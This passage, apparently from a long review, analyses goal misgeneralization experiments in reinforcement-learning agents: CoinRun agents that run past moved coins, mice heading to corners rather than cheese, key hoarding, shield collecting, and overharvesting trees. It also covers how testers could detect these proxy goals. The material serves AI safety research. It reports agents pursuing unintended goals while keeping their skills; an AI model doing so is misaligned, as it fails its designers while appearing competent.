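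$$\Delta V = a\,x_{\text{coin}}+b\,x_{\text{wall}},\qquad a+b=2.$$

Their examples were a network that adds 1 point each for the coin and the wall, and one that adds 3 points for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. A third could add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. In training, all three make nearly the same predictions. If a coin lay on a ledge with no end wall in view, the first would raise its estimate by 1 point, the second by 3 and the third not at all.

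Attribution uses the network's own calculations, so it can in principle distinguish between these cases when a recording of play cannot. But it describes how the network responds to the pictures it is given, and in ordinary pictures the coin always has the same surroundings. Even the yellow-brown shape that the network misidentified as a coin was next to a wall. The coin feature also responded to one of the painted squares in the corner of the picture, the one that turns white when the character runs right at full speed. The team's map of where in the picture the feature responded to coins was mostly blank in the left half, because coins never appear there in training.

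Langosco and colleagues later made simpler attribution maps for their own CoinRun agent, by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, on ordinary levels as well as shifted ones. Someone who had made these maps before moving the coin would have had a reason to suspect the wall, but not proof, because the maps left open whether the coin mattered too and again described only the critic. It was also hard to tell from the maps whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, as some saws appeared to raise it. According to earlier research that *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* cites, maps of this general kind are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour without experiments that change what the agent sees.

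### The published agent on levels with a moved coin

In 2021, the AI Safety Camp team took the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published and ran it on levels with the coin in a random place, to check that it failed in the same way as the agents they had trained. It did. Unless the agent happened to run into the coin, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The team mentioned this in a footnote and gave no count of runs, so it is weaker evidence than their experiments on their own agents. It does show that the careful 2020 study had examined an agent with the wrong goal. The network had not changed since then, so anyone who downloaded it and altered the level generator could have found the same thing.

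The team then repeated parts of the inspection on the shifted levels. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. Several features newly extracted from these levels responded to images with coins, some of which also contained saws or coloured ground, but none responded to coins regardless of the surroundings. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They found it more helpful to follow the critic's estimate through a single run, where it may have reacted to the coin but rose much more as the agent approached the far wall. Their later experiments tested the critic more systematically.

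Hilton responded in the comments and agreed about the behaviour, writing that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He objected to the inspection, partly because the team had mixed two versions of the game. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the shifted levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't have the painted squares that show speed, so the images differed from the training images in more ways than the team had realised. Since the coin feature had responded to one of those squares, their absence might account for part of the change in the features.

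Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the shifted levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each contributed to the critic's estimate. If the coin feature still contributed something, but less than before, it might have dropped off the list of most important features. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on the shifted ones.

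Even a real drop in the coin's contribution might occur because the earlier layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the later layers give the same response less weight. Hilton thought both were probably involved. Feature labels based on example pictures can also mislead, because the examples show only the strongest responses. All the examples for one feature in the 2020 study contained saws, but the feature often responded to platforms without saws.

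These objections do not undermine the main result. The published agent still played well enough to reach the end without the painted squares, so the change of version had not ruined its skills. The team had also trained its own agents on the Procgen version, and they too ignored the coin when tested on that version with only the coin's position changed. It remained uncertain why the coin's apparent importance to the critic had fallen. It was also uncertain whether the network could still detect a coin in a new place, since an agent can detect a coin and still run past it.

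### Signals available before anyone moved the coin

The level generator was the first lead available and the most useful. It never varied the coin's position, so anyone who listed what stayed the same across levels would have known what to change in a test.

| Signal | When it was available | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the level generator | Before training | That training would never show a coin away from the right-hand end |
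| Return during training | During training | Whether the agent was learning to finish levels |
| Success on unseen levels | During and after training | Whether the agent had memorised its practice levels |
| Causes of failure | During and after training | Which hazards the agent still handled badly |
| Moments when the critic was far off | During and after training | Objects that the network misidentified |
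| Features inside the network | After training, in the 2020 study | That the network detected both coins and end walls on ordinary levels |
| Attribution for the critic | After training, in the 2020 study | That the wall might matter as well as the coin, but not which of them the actor was heading for |

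## What moving the coin and the cheese revealed

In September 2019, before anyone moved the coin, Evan Hubinger described how to catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined an agent trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The tester then gives it a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail to find its way around, go to the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. The last possibility worried Hubinger most, because the agent would be using what it had learned to get to the wrong place.

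Hubinger guessed that agents would favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of what the agent sees. To check this, researchers would need a game with several likely proxies, each obvious enough that they could design a level around it. Hubinger also saw that a demonstration could be too easy, because if the designer makes two rewards identical throughout training, it shouldn't be very surprising when the agent pursues the unintended one.

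Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, replied that moving only the arrow would probably leave the agent's skills intact, but that enlarging the maze as well would be more likely to break them. In their CoinRun test and their first maze, Langosco and colleagues moved only one object and kept the rest of the game the same, so any change in behaviour had an obvious cause.

The researchers moved the coin and the cheese because they already suspected that each object's usual position could serve as a proxy. Their experiments were a good way to confirm a suspicion, but they give little idea of how often agents pursue a proxy that nobody suspects. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, many of which they designed to produce goal misgeneralization.

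### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent's choices. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level. Each run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The agent saw one image at a time and had no memory.

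For the test, the generator put the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The agent had never seen such a level and got no further training. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across training runs with ten random seeds.

When the agent did not take the coin, the researchers classified the failure by whether it had reached the end or had died or got stuck on the way. But an agent's goal can also affect whether it gets stuck. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe a level where monsters stand near the coin. Their standard agent stayed on the left and never got past them. Another agent, trained further to pursue the coin, jumped straight to it, because taking the coin ends the level before the monsters matter. Under this rule, the first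 agent's run is a capability failure, although an equally skilled agent with the intended goal might have succeeded.

Langosco and colleagues plotted the rates of the two failures on one chart but measured them on different levels. They measured capability failure on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on shifted levels. The chart therefore shows that the agents could play the ordinary game and that they missed moved coins, but not how often they died on shifted levels. Subtracting the two rates from 100 percent also doesn't give how often the agents took a moved coin.

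### Coins taken by accident

A randomly placed coin is often in the agent's way, so the agent can collect it without seeking it. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for the same number of steps and on the same number of levels as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent took the coin in 59.13 percent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a simple policy that had learned nothing and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down.

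The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it need not mean that the trained agent was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent avoided more hazards and got stuck less often, and so travelled further and ran into more coins. They observed that it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

The invisible-coin baseline is meant to give a fairer comparison by keeping the agent's skill the same and removing only the sight of the coin. Langosco and colleagues marked the baseline's failure rate on their chart, and an agent that ignored the coin should fail at about that rate. Their agents failed less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. Taken at face value, this means the agents were somewhat drawn to the coin.

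Shah and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment. They trained their agents with another algorithm, V-MPO, and gave the network a memory so it could take earlier images into account. They trained with 10 random seeds, kept the best-performing version of the network from each run and tested it on 1,000 episodes. Like the original agents, theirs typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible and tested the agents again, the average reward was nearly identical, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to whether the agents got it.

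Differences in counting could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin plays 100 shifted levels. It touches the coin in 50, dies in 10 before reaching the coin or the end, and reaches the end without the coin in 40. Only 40 of its 50 misses count as goal misgeneralization. If the baseline includes every miss, the agent's failure rate is 10 points below the baseline even though it ignores the coin. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their score differed considerably from the one on Langosco and colleagues' chart, and a member of the earlier team confirmed that the two groups had used different baselines.

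The agents may also have differed, since the two groups used different algorithms and networks. Shah and colleagues picked a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, while Langosco and colleagues placed it anywhere accessible. But the choice of PPO probably doesn't explain the gap. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also trained a CoinRun agent with PPO, and their results suggest that its internal state did not represent the coin at all.

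The evidence suggests that the coin attracted the agents only weakly, if at all. Shah and colleagues' comparison is the easiest to interpret, because they ran the same agents with and without a visible coin and scored them the same way. Even if the coin slightly attracted Langosco and colleagues' agents, they ran past it in many levels where they could have taken it.

### How much variation repaired the goal

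Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20 percent of the levels. At 2 percent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, the agents ran past moved coins far less often, and larger shares helped further. One reader of the chart published in 2021 estimated that 2 percent had cut the failure rate to about a third.

The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as the share increased. The reader suggested that a few random coins may be enough to show the agent that it must do something more complicated than run right, but not enough for the agent to become good at it.

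An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in this training. If it collected randomly placed coins as often as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it would miss about 41 percent of them. Since only 2 percent of levels had randomly placed coins, it would lose about 0.8 percent of its average reward. A researcher watching the return could easily overlook that loss, but over 200 million steps it was enough to change what the agents learned.

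Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move. They set a starting point, such as 80 percent of the way along the level, and placed the coin at random between there and the end, in steps of 10 percent of the level's length. Agents that trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent later collected coins placed anywhere. The small shifts may have been enough because a coin even slightly short of the wall gives an agent a reason to pay attention to it.

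Langosco and colleagues rarely moved the coin but could place it anywhere, while Shah and colleagues moved it often but only short distances. Both repairs worked, so the agents did not need to train on every possible position, but their designers did need to think of varying the coin's position.

Neither experiment shows how little variation in training would have been enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues did not test any shares between zero and 2 percent. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own maze experiment, levels that separated the cheese from the corner had to make up about 10 percent of training, so the share that works in one game is a poor guide to another.

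### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues based their first maze experiment on Hubinger's idea. The agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every square walled off and considers the walls in random order. It removes a wall only if the squares on either side are not yet connected, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two squares. A mouse going directly to a corner therefore passes the cheese only if the cheese is on that route.

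In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. In the test, it could be anywhere, and the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In Hubinger's maze, by contrast, the intended goal was a place and the proxy was a visible marker. If Langosco and colleagues had wanted the mouse to reach the corner, they would have counted the same behaviour as a success. The result therefore suggests that this network and training method favour places over objects, at least in this game, rather than unintended goals as such.

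The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. They varied the size of the region from 1 to 16 and tested each agent with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

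The mistake may have persisted partly because it reduced the reward so little. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that checks the corner first and reaches the cheese ten steps late loses about 1 percent of its reward. But an expected loss of about that size was enough to correct the CoinRun agents, so the small loss alone can't explain why the mouse was harder to correct. The mouse could also have learned a mixed goal, such as going to the corner region and looking for cheese from there, which would work well in training and fail when the cheese was far away.

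Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped this kind of partial failure in their own maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. They tested a trained mouse on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, moving only the cheese, and coloured each square by the return the mouse earned when the cheese was there. They made the same maps for other mice, and those trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels or more advanced methods could reach the cheese in a larger part of the maze.

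An agent can therefore pursue the cheese when it is in some positions and not in others. A tester who tries only one new position might choose one where the mouse reaches the cheese, and conclude that the mouse has the intended goal. Trying many positions in the same maze also makes the results easier to interpret, because the walls and the length of the route to the corner stay the same.

### A yellow gem or a red line

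The wrong goals in CoinRun and the first maze both involved position. To find out what happens without that cue, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random, so the mouse had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

The mouse went to the yellow gem rather than the red line in 89 percent of 102 runs. The count excludes runs in which the mouse had to cross the line to reach the gem, since touching the line on the way would not show that it preferred the line. A mouse with no preference would have chosen the gem about half the time, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner.

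Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. In training, the mouse was rewarded for collecting a yellow line, and the test contained no yellow lines. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the mouse was meant to collect lines and not gems. If it was meant to collect yellow things, it usually chose the right object.

The choice also has more than one possible explanation. The mouse may have been heading for yellow objects or avoiding red ones. Pairing the gem with objects in other colours would help distinguish them.

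Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a related case in which the proxy was a visible object, a dish. The cheese and the dish were in the same place in ordinary levels and usually apart in distinguishing levels. With standard training, this mouse needed only about a tenth as many distinguishing levels as the mouse in their corner maze. This fits the idea that a fixed place is an especially attractive proxy, although two games are too few to establish it.

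### Why one test can rule out the coin but not identify the proxy

Moving the coin shifts the odds between the coin and the end, which ordinary levels leave unchanged. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin still misses it in 1 of every 20 shifted levels that it survives, and an agent that pursues the end takes it by accident in half of them. The two possible outcomes then change the odds by these factors:

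$$\frac{p(\text{misses}\mid\text{coin})}{p(\text{misses}\mid\text{end})}=\frac{1/20}{1/2}=\frac{1}{10},\qquad
\frac{p(\text{takes}\mid\text{coin})}{p(\text{takes}\mid\text{end})}=\frac{19/20}{1/2}=1.9.$$

Each miss divides the odds that the agent is pursuing the coin rather than the end of the level by ten, while each coin taken only about doubles them. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the agent take the coin in five levels and run past it in five others should now put the odds at about 4,000 to 1 against the coin, although the agent got it half the time. This result depends on how often an agent pursuing the end would take the coin by accident. If it would do so 95 percent of the time, the observer would learn nothing about the goal from seeing the agent take or miss a coin.

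The calculation also assumes that the agent could have fetched the coins it missed. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They let an agent trained on ordinary levels explore 50 shifted levels without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin. A person could identify the correct one by choosing between two example images. After another 100,000 steps of training on its own estimate of the coin reward, the agent took the coin in 71.70 percent of shifted levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. The original training had lasted 200 million steps, 2,000 times as long, so the agent probably had many of the necessary skills already, though it may still have been unable to reach some of the remaining coins.

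An observer could not have identified the agent's proxy goal from misses alone, however many there were, because "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" both predict that the agent will run past a coin on a ledge. The agent's behavior at the wall does not distinguish the two goals either. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind the agent, but an agent with either goal might do this.

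Langosco and colleagues let the character run through the end wall to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. An agent heading for the wall would have had a reason to stay there, but this one ran through it in all 114 trials. If the trials were independent, this result would be unlikely with a true stopping rate above about 2.6 percent.

| Candidate goal | Ordinary level | Coin moved to a ledge | Permeable end wall |
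|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the ledge | Depends on where the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the right-hand end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes to the right-hand end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went to the right-hand end | Generally ran past the coin | Ran through the wall every time |

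Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to move right. The permeable wall is good evidence for this, though not conclusive. In training, every successful episode ended at the wall, when the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had to learn what to do after arriving. An agent that steered toward the wall might therefore also have continued through it. Putting a tall wall on one side of the agent and open ground on the other would test more directly whether its goal was to move right or to reach the wall.

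The critic appeared to have learned a different proxy from the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward with and without a coin, in a sample of 950, and concluded that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the end of the level. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would therefore have correctly doubted that it was the coin, but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

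"Keep moving right" could be too simple a description of the agent's rule. The agent might move right only while the ground looks familiar, or only until something blocks its way, and the permeable wall would not distinguish these rules from always moving right. To tell any two rules apart, a tester has to think of both and then find a level where they produce different behaviour.

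## What changing object counts and episode length revealed

In CoinRun and the mazes, researchers changed where an object was or what it looked like. In keys and chests, they changed how many of each a level contained, and in Monster Gridworld, they changed how long the agent played. In Tree Gridworld, they changed nothing, but the agent altered the game by playing it. The proxy goals in these games were imperfect, so an observer might have noticed the wrong goal before any test.

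### Barnett's proposal for keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019, a few days after Hubinger described the maze with the green arrow. The agent moves through a maze and picks up every key it walks over, with no limit on how many it can carry. Each key can open any one chest, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

Barnett wanted chests to be far more common than keys in training, so that an agent on its way to the next key would nearly always pass a chest. The test would reverse the ratio and use a much larger maze. If the agent navigated easily and gathered many keys but opened few chests, it would have kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which helped people when food was scarce and can harm them now that it is plentiful.

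One reader thought the failure would be less likely in an agent that could see the whole maze. Such an agent might learn to take the nearest key to the nearest chest, which works whatever the ratio of keys to chests. An agent that could see only a 5-by-5 area around itself would have to explore, and picking up every key it found would be a sensible habit in training.

Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible. The idea came up again in the comments, after a reader questioned whether collecting keys would be enough to show mesa-optimization. The comparison gives the observer a scale for the trained agent's behaviour, though it can't show what happens inside the network. On a level with 6 keys and 3 chests, the chest-seeking agent would need only 3 keys and the key-seeking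 agent would take all 6. A trained agent that averaged 5.5 keys would be closer to the key-seeking agent. The chest-seeking agent's score would also show how much reward the level offered.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey built the game by adapting Heist, one of the Procgen mazes. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of an episode doing this while chests remained unopened.

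They described the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) gave the same description in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, announcing the results. A reader suggested that the agent might instead be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Both descriptions predict the detours, but an agent following the reader's rule would open every chest if it had enough time. Counting the chests left unopened in episodes where the agent did not get stuck would help decide between them.

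The 2022 paper suggests that the agent may have learned to value keys because they provide more frequent feedback than chests. This makes most sense early in training, when an agent that moves almost at random will find a key more often than it finds a key and then a chest. Later, a skilled agent uses nearly every key it picks up, so it collects keys and opens chests about equally often.

The paper also plots the agent's average return over the course of training, which was much lower on test levels than on training levels. The two kinds of level may have offered different amounts of reward, so this gap alone doesn't show that the agent learned a wrong goal. The highest possible return depends on whichever is fewer, keys or chests. Three keys and six chests allow three openings, and so do six keys and three chests. But if training levels had six keys and twelve chests, and test levels had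 six keys and three chests, the maximum would fall from six to three, and even a perfect agent would lose half its return.

Langosco and colleagues give the ratios of keys to chests but not the numbers, so the chart does not show how much of the drop the agent could have avoided. In the 2025 version of the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, levels have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent can open at most three chests in either.

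Even when the maximum is the same, unnecessary keys cost the agent surprisingly little. Suppose each chest is worth 1 point and an efficient agent opens three of them at steps 40, 80 and 120. If each of the three spare keys takes 20 steps to collect, an agent that collects them all loses 60 steps. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened after the detour keeps

$$0.999^{60}\approx 0.94$$

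of its value, a loss of about 6 percent. The total loss depends on how many chests the agent opens before the detour.

| Behaviour with 6 keys and 3 chests | Chests opened | Discounted return | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opens the chests at steps 40, 80 and 120 | 3 | 2.77 | none |
| Collects the spare keys before the last chest | 3 | 2.72 | 2% |
| Collects the spare keys before the first chest | 3 | 2.61 | 6% |
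| Opens two chests, then chases the keys in its inventory | 2 | 1.88 | 32% |

Halving the value of a chest would take a delay of about 690 steps. If the chart adds up rewards without discounting them, a delay doesn't lower the return unless the episode ends first. Short detours therefore can't explain a much lower return, which suggests that the agent left chests unopened or that the test levels offered less reward.

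The agent's attempts to collect the keys in its inventory could explain some of those unopened chests, but they are hard to classify. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a capability failure. Here the agent gets stuck because it mistakes a picture of a key for a key it can pick up. But an agent whose only goal was to open chests, and which already had enough keys, would have had little reason to go after another one, so the mistake is also some evidence that the agent was pursuing keys.

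The best evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal is that it repeatedly made detours for keys it could not use. Running Barnett's hand-coded agents on the same test levels would have made this evidence easier to measure by showing how many keys an efficient agent picks up and how many chests it opens.

Training gave little evidence of the problem. Chests outnumbered keys two to one, so every key could open a chest, and the agent never had a key it didn't need. Observers could still see whether it fetched a distant key before using the one it had, but that mistake reduces the reward only slightly. If it delays a chest by 40 steps, the agent loses about 4 percent of that chest's value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that, in their version, levels with few keys and many chests separate the two goals only slightly, because an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them too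 early but still opens chests.

An observer would have needed to work out the best route to spot this habit, because some apparent detours would have been efficient, such as when the second key was on the way to a group of chests. A regular preference for distant keys would have been a warning, but it would not have shown how far the agent would go for keys that opened nothing.

### Playing on after the monsters are gone

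In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues kept the objects and rules the same and let the agent play for longer. The board is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent sees the whole board and the number of shields it is carrying, up to ten. When a monster reaches an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear, so five shields are enough to remove every monster. After that, only apples are worth collecting.

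The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length and at least three billion steps of training per agent. For each length they discarded the best and worst seeds, then tested each of the remaining eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. In the longer test episodes, they often kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, because 100 steps was long enough to include time without monsters.

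Shah and colleagues also plotted an agent that moved at random. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 and 200 steps picked up shields at roughly the same rate as this random agent, which suggests that they were no longer looking for shields. The comparison serves the same purpose as the invisible-coin baseline in CoinRun, but it is less exact because an agent that crosses the board to reach apples takes a different path from a random one and may run into more or fewer shields by accident.

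The agents trained on 25-step episodes still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. In their video descriptions, they write that such an agent "doesn't switch completely to collecting apples". A tester who recorded only whether the agent ate apples after the monsters had gone would have missed the failure. To find it, the tester had to compare how many apples and shields the agent collected with the totals for an agent trained on longer episodes.

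The training rewards distinguished the two goals, but the designers already knew the rewards. To find out what the agent had learned, an observer needed to see it choose between apples and shields when there were no monsters, and that situation rarely arose in 25-step episodes.

The observer could have created that opportunity at any point in training by letting the agent continue past step 25. This is easier than moving the coin because the observer doesn't have to design a new level or already suspect something about shields. It is also a natural check, since designers often train agents in short episodes and then use them for longer. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey give the example of a factory controller trained on episodes of fixed length. In the real factory, the episode never ends, and conditions slowly drift from those in training.

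A mistaken belief could also explain the extra shields. An agent that has rarely seen a board without monsters might collect shields as a precaution, as though more monsters were about to arrive. One could test this by placing an agent that already has ten shields, the maximum, on a board without monsters. If it still went to shields rather than apples, precaution would be a poor explanation.

In the comments on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper, one of the researchers recalled that they had chosen Monster Gridworld's mechanism in advance and adjusted the game until the results were fairly clean. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent by giving each one a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn. Another early version of the agent moved almost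 at random, possibly because the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route had little benefit.

### Felling the last tree

The agent in Tree Gridworld learns while it plays, in a game that never restarts. The 10×10 board starts with ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow more often when more trees are standing. To earn the most over a long period, it has to leave enough trees standing for others to grow back.

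If $n$ trees remain and $n$ is below 10, the chance that a new one appears at a random empty place is

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

Taking this as the chance at each step gives the following rates.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 12 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 6 steps |
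| 6 | 24.3% | 4 steps |
| 9 | 28.8% | 3 to 4 steps |

The rate at which trees regrow changes only gradually between nine trees and one, then drops almost to zero when none are left. Over a long period, the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it can earn at most about 0.29 points per step. To get close to that, it has to keep most of the trees standing.

Shah and colleagues ran the agent on 256 copies of the board at once. At first it acted randomly and rarely chopped a tree, so each board usually had ten. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping when only a few were left, and most boards ended up bare. The reward then stayed close to zero for a long time, until the agent learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained. The trees grew back, and in the end the agent chopped readily only when at least seven were standing.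 Shah and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other random seeds.

The growth rates help explain the slow recovery. If all 256 boards were bare, a tree would appear on one of them about once every 3,900 steps. If the agent chopped it down, that board would be bare again, but if the agent left it alone, another would appear about 12 steps later on average. The agent therefore had few chances to learn the benefit of leaving a tree, and it lost most of them when it chopped trees down out of habit.

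The agent had no separate test phase, so Shah and colleagues treat everything it has experienced so far as training and whatever it meets next as the test, a new situation in which its goal can fail. Until its reward first peaked, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always helped, so its experience fitted both the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably. The agent then became good enough at chopping to leave few trees on the board, and in that situation the two goals called for different behaviour.

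The failure was visible without any special level because the agent began to lose the same reward it was learning from, whereas an agent that heads for the wall in ordinary CoinRun still earns its reward. But the fall in reward alone doesn't show why the agent failed, because once no trees are left, a skilled agent and one that has forgotten how to chop both earn nothing.

To find out how the agent would treat the trees if there were any, Shah and colleagues measured its "affinity" for them. They took copies of the agent from different stages of learning and ran each for 200 steps on a board with $n$ trees, where every felled tree immediately grew back somewhere. They compared its return $\rho_n^\pi$ with the average return $\rho_n^b$ of a random agent and the average return $\rho_n^g$ of a greedy agent that always goes after trees:

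$$a_n^\pi=\frac{\rho_n^\pi-\rho_n^b}{\rho_n^g-\rho_n^b}.$$

An agent with an affinity of 0 chops about as many trees as the random agent, and one with an affinity of 1 chops as many as the greedy agent. Suppose with three trees on the board, the random agent chops 4 in 200 steps and the greedy agent chops 40. An agent that chops 22 then has an affinity of 0.5. The greedy agent provides the kind of reference point Barnett had wanted from a hand-coded key collector.

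Just before the collapse, the agent had a clearly positive affinity with one to three trees. By the time the trees began to recover, its affinity with that few trees was close to zero. At the end of learning, its affinity was close to zero for one to six trees and rose sharply at seven. A low value on its own could mean either that the agent was leaving trees alone or that it was bad at reaching them. But the final agent chopped efficiently when there were more trees, which suggests that it was choosing to leave them when there were few.

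Affinity is still an imperfect guide to how the agent behaves in the real game. Shah and colleagues measured it with randomly placed trees, but in normal play the agent chops nearby trees first, so the remaining trees tend to be farther away.

The agent used its skill at chopping trees in a way that destroyed its future reward. Some readers may still see the collapse as an ordinary stage of learning rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent had never experienced a bare board and eventually corrected itself. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little further tuning be enough for the agent to do the intended task, and this agent took a long time to recover. But part of the delay came from the lack of trees to learn from, so the slow recovery does not show that sustainable chopping was difficult for the agent.

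Tree Gridworld began as a version of Monster Gridworld without restarts. According to the same comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers could not find a learning algorithm that worked in that version, and the agent often didn't even learn to collect shields. They removed the shields to simplify the game, and after they adjusted the settings, the agent learned to chop trees fairly quickly.

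*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) described an attempt to rebuild the game, whose code was not public at the time. The new version follows the published rules but looks like a Procgen game, and its agent is trained with PPO instead of V-MPO. After about 100,000 steps, the agent was in the early stages of learning to chop trees. The project had not yet tried to reproduce the collapse, which would have needed a much longer run.

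The problem was visible in the number of trees before it was visible in the reward. While the agent was improving, its reward rose as the trees became scarcer, which the growth rule showed could not last. With three trees standing, for example, chopping more than about 0.17 trees per step outpaces regrowth. By the time the reward fell, most boards were already losing their last trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

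## How visible the wrong goal was to someone watching the test

Moving the coin reveals the wrong goal only if someone notices what the agent does next. That depends on what the person can see and already knows. A scorer sees only the intended reward from each episode, a viewer watches the game knowing that the coin is the goal, and a newcomer watches without knowing the goal.

### What the CoinRun videos show

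Shah and colleagues published video clips of their CoinRun agents alongside the paper. Some show an agent that trained with the coin always at the end of the level playing levels with the coin somewhere else. It dodges monsters and obstacles, goes past the coin, and stays at the end until time runs out, receiving zero reward. Others show that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level dodges hazards just as well and gets the coin.

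The group says it cherry-picked the clips on its main page, and it links to others selected at random. The cherry-picked clips show clearly what the failure looks like but not how common it is, since an episode in which the agent happens to bump into the coin would make a poor demonstration.

The clips are easy to interpret. The game has only one goal, and the coin is a distinct object, so a viewer can compare where the agent went with where the coin was. Episodes are short, and an agent that runs past the coin at a perfect player's pace spends at least half of the 1,000 steps at the wall. On ordinary levels it never waits there, because touching the coin ends the level.

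A newcomer could easily mistake the same clip for a skilful run to the finish, because in most platform games the goal is to finish the level and the items along the way are a bonus. The long wait at the wall might look odd, but the newcomer could just as well put it down to a fault in the game as to a mistake by the player.

Someone who sees only the score learns that the agent failed but not how, because the agent earns zero whether it dies on the first saw or reaches the wall without the coin. Averages over many levels are not much clearer. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, the standard agent collected 59.13 percent of moved coins, the ACE agent collected 71.70 percent, and a "prudent" version, trained on the average of ACE's two candidate rewards, collected 65.42 percent. After 100 levels each, the gap between the standard agent and the ACE agent would be less than twice its standard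 error, so someone who saw only the scores could attribute it to chance.

A viewer could tell the standard agent from the ACE agent by watching a single level. The standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin.

### How accidental pickups hide the failure

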